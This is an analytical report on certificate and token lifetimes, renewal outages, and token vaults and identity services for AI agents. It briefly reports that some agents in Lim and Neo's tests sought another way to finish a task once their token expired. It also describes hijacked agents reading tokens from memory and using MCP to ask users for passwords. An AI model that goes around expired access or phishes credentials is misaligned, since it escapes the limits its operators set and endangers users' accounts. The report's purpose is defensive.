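HARICA, a Greek issuer, objected to an early draft. Its representative, Dimitris Zacharopoulos, argues in *Discussion Period Begins* that a domain's former owner can misuse an old certificate only by intercepting traffic, and that the new owner can ask the issuer to revoke it. HARICA was willing to accept 100 days by 2030. It expected the number of certificates to double each year for three years, and said issuers could plan for four times their current volume but not easily for eight. Some customers with old systems would have to hire people just to replace certificates.

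Aaron Gable replied that many automated programs already check several times a day whether a renewal is due, so a shorter lifetime requires no change to them. Zacharopoulos agreed that for customers with reliable automation it makes no difference whether a certificate lasts 100 days or 10. They still disagreed about how quickly everyone else could automate. The draft seems to have set the 47-day limit for 2028. The final ballot, which HARICA voted for, moved it to 2029.

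Some issuers that abstained had other doubts. In its reply to Wilson's *Voting Period Begins* (2025), IdenTrust supported automation but saw no proven security benefit in shortening the lifetimes of certificates that also confirm an organisation's identity. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, feared that sites unable to automate might stop using encryption.

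The ballot also cuts how long an issuer can rely on an earlier check that a customer controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Gable explains that an intruder who controls a site briefly can pass the check once, then request another certificate on the last day that the check still counts. This could let the intruder impersonate the site for up to 796 days (398 + 398) under the old limits, compared with 57 (10 + 47) under the new ones. Agents' tokens have the same problem when the access token is short-lived but the grant behind it isn't.

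### Six-day certificates

Let's Encrypt, a free issuer run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), has gone much further than the ballot. ISRG's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* describes certificates that last 160 hours. They contain no address where a browser could check for revocation, because ISRG considers revocation unreliable and expects the short lifetime to make it less necessary. The forum's rules allow this. They don't require issuers to revoke certificates below a certain length, which the forum first set at ten days and later cut to seven.

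A thief who copies the private key for one of Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates at a random moment can use it for about 80 hours on average, and the owner can't shorten that. Site owners have to opt in to these certificates, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. When Let's Encrypt announced them in 2024, it was preparing for the possibility of issuing 20 times as many certificates as before, according to a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Short-Lived Certificates Coming to Let's Encrypt* (2024).

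### Outages from expired certificates

Companies' own accounts show how renewals fail in practice. The cases below come from Zendesk (2025), CyberFOX's *SSL Certificate Automation Failure* (2025), Tse's *Post Mortem* (2026), Patti's *MIT xPRO outage* (2026), and Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026).

| Service | Date | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
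| Zendesk, customer-service software | 22 September 2025 | Nearly 9 hours | New certificates didn't reach the system that needed them |
| CyberFOX, a password manager | 3 December 2025 | About 12 hours | The automatic import of a new certificate failed |
| ImprovMX, email forwarding | 14–15 May 2026 | About 6 hours | Automatic renewal had lost its own credential |
| MIT xPRO, online courses | 3 June 2026 | About 1 hour | Another system's settings blocked automatic renewal |
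| Lucidworks, search software | 27 July 2026 | About 90 minutes | Nobody carried out a manual renewal |

Only Lucidworks relied on a person to renew the certificate. At ImprovMX, somebody had rotated the renewal program's credential incorrectly in April, which locked the program out. Renewals failed silently for weeks, and an outside monitoring service failed to warn of the expiry. Incomplete rotation at Aqua Security had instead let attackers back in.

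Noticing the problem took far longer than fixing it. ImprovMX's certificate had expired just over five and a half hours before Tse saw the problem mentioned in a report on departing customers. A new certificate was working 35 minutes after he started investigating. At CyberFOX, somebody spotted the fault the next morning, and the repair took 15 minutes. At MIT, the renewal program started trying 30 days before expiry and was stuck the whole time, but the first alerts did not come until nine minutes after the certificate expired.

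Renewal can also break a working system. Marfeel's *Infrastructure Issues* describes a 31-minute outage that began when the company distributed a renewed certificate inside its network. Its backup systems relied on the same certificate, so they failed too.

Other outages are blamed on expired certificates with less evidence. Microsoft 365 had problems from 31 August to 3 September 2026, and Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) attributed them to a forgotten renewal because a reader had received an error message about an expired certificate. Microsoft blamed a "core authentication configuration", and Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026) notes that its public summary doesn't mention an expired certificate. 12happy's *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026) says the cause of a reported failure of British Airways' in-flight Wi-Fi on 30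 November is also unknown.

### Do shorter lifetimes cause more outages?

The forum's schedule probably caused none of the outages in the table, because any effect of its first reduction in certificate lifetimes would only have started to appear in the autumn. A 200-day certificate issued on 15 March 2026 expired on 1 October. DigiCert, a large issuer, switched to 199 days on 24 February, so its first 199-day certificates expired around 11 September. MIT's certificate was a 90-day type that Let's Encrypt has issued for years.

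Older data are mixed. *No domain left behind* (2016) followed domain names with Let's Encrypt's 90-day certificates and found that more than 70% were still renewing after a year. The rest include domains where automation failed, but also sites that closed or changed issuer. *Missed Opportunities* (2022) scanned industrial devices and found expired certificates on many of them, even though the ones from public issuers had fairly short lifetimes. Long lifetimes didn't prevent the problem either. For one common protocol, up to 21% of the devices with certificates from private issuers presented expired ones, and most private certificates ran longer than the guidelines recommend. But the software connecting to those devices apparently didn't check expiry dates, so their owners had little reason to renew.

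Simple arithmetic shows what automation has to achieve. If a company has 1,000 certificates and replaces each one at expiry, the number of renewals a year is:

- 1,000 × 365 / 398 ≈ 920 at the old limit
- 1,000 × 365 / 47 ≈ 7,770 at the new limit

If the company's staff miss one renewal in 100, they will cause about nine outages a year with 398-day certificates and 78 with 47-day certificates. To keep outages at nine with 47-day certificates, they could miss only about one renewal in 850. Careful staff might manage that, but at an hour per renewal, the work would grow from about half of one person's job to more than four full-time jobs. Software that fails once in 1,000 renewals would cause about eight outages a year with 47-day certificates.

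Shorter credential lifetimes probably cause more outages at companies that renew by hand, but may reduce them at companies that automate renewal and check that the automation works. They also expose a broken renewal sooner. ImprovMX's mistake took weeks to cause harm, and by then nobody was thinking about the credential. With a one-hour credential, the same mistake would have caused an outage that afternoon, and whoever made the change could have reversed it.

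Automation also helps in emergencies. In October 2026, the issuer GoDaddy revoked more than 400,000 certificates because of a compliance fault, according to Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026). Nobody had stolen anything, but every affected customer suddenly needed a replacement. A company that renews by software can treat this as a routine renewal, provided the software detects the revocation.

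### Fifty thousand tokens every five minutes

Agents' tokens need renewing far more often. If a company runs 10,000 agents with five tokens each, and every token lasts five minutes, its issuers have to create

10,000 × 5 / 300 ≈ 167 tokens a second

With one-hour tokens, the rate is about 14 renewals a second. This rate and the five-minute rate both assume that agents replace tokens exactly at expiry. Renewing after two-thirds of the lifetime is safer but increases the rate by half, from about 167 to 250 renewals a second for five-minute tokens.

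Providers often limit how many requests they accept from one customer. If the limit were 100 a second, these agents could easily use one-hour tokens but not five-minute ones. The limit also affects recovery. After an interruption in which all 50,000 tokens expire, every agent requests a new one at once. An issuer that handles 300 requests a second clears the queue in 167 seconds, before the first new tokens are due for renewal at 200 seconds. One that handles 200 a second never catches up unless some agents wait or stop.

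### How long there is to repair a failed issuer

Renewing early leaves time for repairs if the issuer fails. This table assumes that renewal starts after two-thirds of the lifetime and that the company's tokens or certificates were issued at evenly spread times:

| Lifetime | Time left when renewal starts | Share expired after a 30-minute failure |
|---|---|---|
| 47 days | About 16 days | None |
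| 160 hours | 53 hours | None |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 25% |
| 5 minutes | 100 seconds | All |

The 25% comes from the spread of expiry times. When the issuer fails, the one-hour tokens have between 20 and 60 minutes left, and a quarter of them have less than 30.

Failures of this length do happen. Pingoru's *DigiCert Alert* (2026) records that DigiCert's issuing service was down for 30 minutes on 12 February 2026. Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026) records that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for almost two and a half hours on 8 May. Neither outage would have affected a site with a working certificate that had 16 days left. Cloudflare's *SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue* (2026) reports trouble deploying some new certificates in November, while those already in use kept working.

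Services that issue tokens can be down for longer than a short-lived token lasts. On 3 March 2025, unresponsive servers prevented Microsoft 365 from renewing login tokens for nearly three hours, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Attributes Recent Microsoft 365 Outage to Authentication Token Failure*. Agents with one-hour tokens would all have stopped within the first hour. Microsoft's 28-hour tokens, which are renewed after two-thirds of their lifetime, would still have had more than nine hours left when renewal was due.

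A long token lifetime doesn't help with every failure. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts preliminary Root Cause Analysis for yesterday's major Microsoft 365 outage* reports that Azure Active Directory, now Entra ID, was down for 14 hours in 2021. iTnews' *Wrongly removed key caused Azure Active Directory outage* traces this to a signing key that Microsoft removed by mistake. Services reject a token once they stop trusting the key that signed it, however long the token has left.

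A company can run several copies of its broker, but the copies may share a fault, as Marfeel's backup systems did. It can also store a long-lived emergency key to keep agents running, but a thief can steal that key at any time.

### Delays and clock errors

Renewal adds little delay per call if an agent uses each token many times. Suppose a renewal takes 100 milliseconds and the agent makes ten calls a second. Renewing every 200 seconds adds an average of 0.05 milliseconds to each of the 2,000 calls made in that time. Requesting a new token for every call adds the full 100 milliseconds to each one. When tokens are reused, software can hide most of the delay by renewing in the background, but it can't do that if the broker needs the details of each action before issuing a token for it.

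Clock errors matter more as lifetimes shrink. If an agent checks a five-minute token's expiry time against a clock that is two minutes slow, it will try to renew the token 320 seconds after issue, 20 seconds after it expired. The same error makes no practical difference to a 47-day certificate. The agent can avoid the problem by counting seconds from when it receives the token. If the service's clock is wrong, though, the service needs to allow some leeway.

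### Moving old systems

Many programs read a credential only when they start. 12happy lists this as one reason a renewed certificate can still appear expired. The new file is on the disk, but the web server keeps using the old one in memory until someone reloads the server. A load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, may also hold its own copy, or one of several servers may miss the update. To use five-minute tokens with an old tool that reads its API key at start-up, a company has to rewrite the tool, restart it every few minutes, or put a separate program in front of it that adds a current token to each request.

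The debate over the ballot gives some idea of how long such changes take. HARICA cited W3Techs website surveys showing that 26.9% of top sites used encryption by default in January 2018 and 77.4% did four years later. Gable objected that those sites had to set up a process for getting certificates, while a shorter lifetime only means running an existing process more often. By that reasoning, companies whose agents use fixed API keys face the slower kind of change, because they have no renewal process to run more often.

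Estimates of the cost come mostly from vendors. DigiCert, which sells certificates and software for managing them, estimates that certificate failures cost some firms more than $250,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000*). That figure is for the worst-affected firms, so it is a poor guide to what a typical firm loses, and an agent that can't read a bug ticket for an hour costs its owner far less.

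### How agent tokens differ from certificates

Anyone who visits a site receives a copy of its certificate, which is useless without the private key, so shortening the certificate's lifetime mainly protects against outdated information and stolen keys. Agents usually carry bearer tokens, which a thief can use within seconds of copying them, so the case for short lifetimes is stronger for tokens than for certificates. But even a 47-day certificate lasts more than 13,000 times as long as a five-minute token, so the record of certificate outages can't show how often renewal would fail if it happened every five minutes.

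Site owners can also change issuers. Lucidworks did so during its outage, although proving control of its domains to the new issuer took extra time. But if GitHub can't issue installation tokens, the coding agent can't get them anywhere else.

Two workers that share a single-use refresh token can lock each other out if they renew at the same moment. Two servers can renew a certificate at the same moment without harm, because renewal doesn't normally cancel the old certificate.

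An expired website certificate can cut off all of the site's visitors at once, while an expired token usually stops one agent until it renews the token. Unlike a website, though, an agent may look for another way to finish its task, as some did in Lim and Neo's tests.

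## Token vaults and agent identity services on the market

A token vault is a service that stores users' refresh tokens and gives agents access tokens on request, so companies don't have to build token renewal themselves. Auth0, AWS, Google and specialist firms such as Arcade offer one. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a related service that gives each agent its own identity, to which administrators attach permissions.

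### From one consent to many tokens

Auth0 and AWS both explain their vaults with an agent that puts a meeting in a user's Google calendar. AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* gives this sequence:

1. The user signs in to a web application, which receives a token that identifies the user.
2. The user asks for a meeting, and the application passes the request and the user's token to the agent.
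3. The agent sends the user's token to AgentCore Identity. The service checks the signature and expiry time, then returns a second token, which represents this agent working for this user.
4. The agent presents the second token and asks for access to the calendar. The vault has no Google token for this user yet, so it returns a link to Google's consent page.
5. The user approves. The vault collects the tokens from Google and files them under the agent's ID and the user's ID.
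6. The agent asks again, receives a Google access token and creates the meeting.

The next time, the user doesn't see the consent page. If the stored access token has expired, the service renews it. Alibaba Cloud's *获取OAuth Access Token* ("Obtaining an OAuth access token") describes the same process, so the design isn't unique to American vendors.

The consent link in step 4 is a weak point. If one employee requests the link and a colleague uses it to approve access, the first employee's agent could gain access to the colleague's calendar. According to AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding*, the customer's application is responsible for checking that the same person requested and approved access. The link expires after ten minutes, which limits the opportunity but doesn't replace the check.

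### Who ends up holding the access token

In the AWS sequence, the vault keeps the refresh token but gives the agent's software a Google access token. AWS's reference page for the request, *GetResourceOauth2Token*, shows the token in the reply. A developer can keep the token out of the text that the language model reads, and Hightower, who writes about building agents, explains how AWS's programming tools pass it straight to the function that needs it. But a hijacked agent that can run its own code in the same process might still read the token from memory.

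Arcade goes further by making the call for the agent. The agent names a tool, such as one that sends an email, and Arcade's server adds the user's token and contacts the mail service. The model and the program around it never receive the token. This design has the same strengths and limits as the healthcare broker described earlier.

### How the services differ

According to Auth0's *Refresh Token Exchange with Token Vault*, an application gets a Google token by sending its own login secret, a refresh token that Auth0 issued for the user, and the name of the connected account. The application now holds Auth0's refresh token instead of Google's. A thief who copies the Auth0 token and the login secret can keep requesting Google tokens. The thief could probably also get tokens for the user's other connected accounts by changing the account name in the request.

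Customers also have to turn off refresh-token rotation for the application, so they lose rotation's ability to detect stolen refresh tokens. Auth0 suggests using DPoP to tie its own tokens to the application's private key, but the Google token the vault returns is still a bearer token. In Auth0's sample response, the Google token has 1,377 seconds (about 23 minutes) left, because the vault returns a stored token if it is still valid.

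That sample token has eight permissions, including full access to the calendar, although the task is to schedule one meeting. A renewed token has the same permissions as the old one, so the user's first approval determines what the agent can do from then on. AWS's example requests only permission to manage calendar events, and its software specifies permissions in each request.

AWS has also added a way to narrow tokens for services that accept its token exchange. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes a token that works at one service and identifies both the user and the agent, so anyone reading the service's log can tell the agent's actions from the user's.

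Entra Agent ID focuses more on tracking agents. Microsoft lets companies assign each agent a sponsor, the person responsible for it, and transfers that role automatically if the sponsor leaves. This could have caught the agent in Kolhe's example, which kept reading customer data after the employee who approved it had left. Microsoft says a separate policy, still in preview, disables an agent's identity after 90 days without activity and deletes it after 455.

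For Google's service, Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, describes a design from the consultancy Sakura Sky. Google's Agent Identity gives each agent a workload identity, and its "auth manager" holds a user's token for an outside service once the user has consented. Stevens's agent uses four tools, but only one of them needs the auth manager:

- For company documents, the application gets a token in the employee's name for each query and passes it to the agent.
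- For email, the agent only drafts a message. The application sends it after the employee approves, so the agent never holds a mail token.
- For a database with a fixed set of tables, the agent uses its own identity.
- For an outside ticketing service, the auth manager supplies the employee's token.

A company that sorts its tools this way has fewer refresh tokens to lose.

In the table, an asterisk marks a security claim supported only by the vendor's own statements. The other entries also come mostly from vendors' documentation, but they describe behaviour that a customer can check by using the product.

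| | Auth0 Token Vault | AWS AgentCore Identity | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Google Agent Identity | Arcade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Users' access and refresh tokens | The same, plus API keys and applications' login secrets | Agents' identities and permissions | Users' tokens for outside services | Users' tokens, each kept separate* |
| Token lifetime | Set by the outside service | Set by the outside service | Presumably Entra ID's usual 60 to 90 minutes | Set by the outside service | Set by the outside service |
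| How scope is set | By the user's consent | In each request, within the user's consent | By templates and policies | By the user's consent | By each tool, within the user's consent |
| Sender constraint | For Auth0's own tokens only | Depends on the outside service | Not among the features listed at release | Depends on the outside service | Depends on the outside service |
| Revocation | Later exchanges fail once the user withdraws consent | At the outside service | Disabling a template stops all its agents "instantly"* | At the outside service | At the outside service |
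| Release | Generally available, 19 November 2025 | Introduced August 2025; token exchange generally available, April 2026 | Generally available, April 2026 | Described by Stevens, October 2026 | On the market by April 2026 |

The dates for Auth0, AWS and Microsoft come from Auth0 (2025), AWS News' *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* (2025) and Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's release note.

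The revocation row needs some caution because neither Microsoft's nor Auth0's method necessarily cancels the access tokens an agent already has. Microsoft advertises that disabling a template, or blueprint, instantly shuts down every agent made from it, while Auth0 promises only that future token exchanges will fail.

### Many users' tokens in one place

The main objection to a vault is that one break-in can expose everyone who uses it. The thefts at Salesloft and Context.ai both worked this way. Arcade compares the Context.ai case with thefts connected to Heroku and Travis CI in 2022 and CircleCI in 2023, all of which held other firms' credentials for building or running software. Arcade argues that agents make the problem worse, because a product that doesn't know which tools a user will need tends to ask for access to all of them.

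Whether a vault is still safer than separate storage depends on how often thieves break into each. Suppose 100 companies each hold 300 refresh tokens, and each company has a 2% chance of a break-in every year. Thieves then take an average of

100 × 0.02 × 300 = 600 tokens a year

If the companies move all 30,000 tokens to a vault with a 0.5% chance of a break-in, the average number of exposed tokens falls to 150, but a single break-in exposes all 30,000. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones. A specialist vendor probably protects its servers better than a typical customer does, but it also attracts more skilled attackers. An intruder at one of the 100 companies can still use that company's agent to request tokens from the vault.

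Forgotten accounts add to the risk. Auth0 deletes a refresh token when it reaches the outside service's expiry date, or after more than a year without use. Someone who tries an agent only once may therefore leave a token in the vault for a year. Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months without use, but not every service has such a limit.

### Encryption

Vendors say they encrypt the tokens. According to AWS's *Data encryption*, AWS encrypts each customer's vault with a key that AWS owns, unless the customer supplies one. Either way, the same key covers every user's tokens in the vault.

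Encryption protects tokens well if a thief copies a disk or a backup. It does much less against an intruder who controls the vault's software, because that software has to decrypt tokens to answer agents' requests. Because the tokens stolen from Context.ai worked, Arcade infers that either the company hadn't encrypted them or the intruder could also reach the key. A separate key for each user wouldn't help if the same software could use all the keys.

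Storing the application's login secret separately from the refresh tokens may help more. AWS has each customer register its own application with Google, which issues that application a secret. Google normally requires this secret for renewals, so a thief who copied only the refresh tokens couldn't use them. Since June 2026, customers have been able to keep such secrets in their own AWS store, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now allows you to bring your own secrets* (2026). If the refresh tokens leak, the customer can replace the secret and disable the old one, which should stop the thief from renewing any of them. But AgentCore Identity still reads the secret when it renews a token, so an intruder inside that service could get both the secret and the tokens.

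### Separate customers

Auth0's *Token Vault with Organizations Support Is Generally Available* says the vault keeps a separate record for each organisation a user belongs to, so that no corporate customer can reach another's tokens. It claims this isolation is "guaranteed by architecture, not by policy". A consultant who works for two clients would connect a Google account once for each.

Auth0's *Token Vault* states that a connected account belongs to the individual user's profile, and that the organisation determines the login and policies for the session. Both statements could be accurate, but they don't make clear whether tokens are kept separate between organisations. Auth0 cites no outside test of this separation, so a customer that depends on it should test it by connecting an account under one organisation and requesting its token under another.

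Arcade recommends that customers run its software on their own servers. A break-in at another customer then can't reach their tokens, and they don't have to trust Arcade to keep the tokens separate. However, they must secure the servers themselves, and may do it less well than Arcade would.

Arcade also replies that each tool gets its own narrow token. This limits the damage from one stolen token, but someone who steals the vault's contents gets the tokens for every tool a user has connected. Arcade concedes that its design doesn't make its central systems "invincible".

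### Tying stored tokens to an agent and a user

AWS says that only the agent and user who originally obtained a credential can retrieve it. The strength of that protection depends on how the service identifies the user. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* describes two methods. In the first, the application forwards the signed token from the user's login, and AWS checks it. In the second, the application sends only a user ID, and AWS accepts it without checking that the user is present.

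Suppose 2,000 employees have connected their calendars, and an intruder takes over the application for two hours. If the application identifies users only by ID, the intruder can work through the staff list and collect 2,000 Google tokens. If it must present signed login tokens, the intruder can use only those that arrive during the break-in and any unexpired ones the application already holds. In AWS's sample set-up, login tokens expire after 60 minutes. If 50 different employees use the agent each hour, the intruder can therefore reach at most 150 calendars, 50 from the hour before the break-in and 100 from the two hours during it.

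AWS recommends the signed method for production and tells customers to restrict which programs may state a user ID. Hightower lists the unchecked ID among three mistakes that break AgentCore logins in production. Stevens finds a similar remaining risk in the Google design, where whoever controls the application can act as recently active employees. This is the best supported of the replies, because the documentation explains exactly what the service checks and when. It protects against a compromised agent or application, but not against a break-in at the vault.

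### Doing without a vault

Subramanian and Sengupta doubt that central management of agents' identities can work at large scale. They propose that users sign each permission with their own private key, so that no company has to store users' refresh tokens.

In one example, a user planning a trip to Paris signs a token that gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000. The coordinating agent signs a narrower token that lets a flight-booking agent reserve seats for up to $1,500 but not pay for them. Once the user approves the whole plan, the coordinating agent cancels these tokens and issues new ones that allow payment. Each service checks the chain of signatures back to the user and refuses any token that permits more than the one before it.

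A thief would then have to attack users one at a time. But airlines and hotels would have to register users' public keys and agree on a token format. They would also still need to contact a central service to learn whether a user had cancelled a token. The design is a proposal, whereas vaults work with the OAuth connections that Google, Slack and GitHub already offer.

### How many companies use them

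Nobody seems to have published how many companies use each of these services. Otsuka and colleagues found that only about a fifth of organisations treat an agent as a party with its own identity, which suggests that most don't use such a service consistently. The finding doesn't show whether that fifth bought a vault, built a broker or gave each agent an ordinary account.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Drawing partly on these, NIST reports that people commonly give their personal and work credentials to agents. Respondents chose to take part, so their comments can't show how common this is.

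### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) consists mostly of questions, such as how agents differ from other software and which standards need to change.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 27 August post by Fisher and Galluzzo, recommends that companies give every agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. It also calls for narrow tokens that work at only one service, and argues that companies can already issue these with standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. It recommends DPoP to protect against token theft. A vault that returns a broad Google bearer token therefore follows only part of this advice.

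The post also warns against asking people for too many approvals. Vaults reduce the number of requests, which AWS advertises as a benefit, but they do so by making one approval last for months, so the user needs to read it carefully. NIST also points out that MCP lets an agent ask its user for information during a task, and that a hijacked agent could use this to ask for a password.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, the draft of which the August post had recommended. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), followed on 27 October and covers how companies should design the systems that manage agents' identities.

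*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation. AWS is less strict because it ties a stored token to an agent's ID, which can stay the same when the developer changes the model.

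NIST's posts and guidelines don't bind private companies, and the Coalition can't compel anyone, but a customer can make the recommendations binding on a vendor by writing them into a contract. NIST's project on agent identity is at an early stage, with a draft description to come, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. For now the project covers agents that a company runs or trusts. It may later cover agents from untrusted outside sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.
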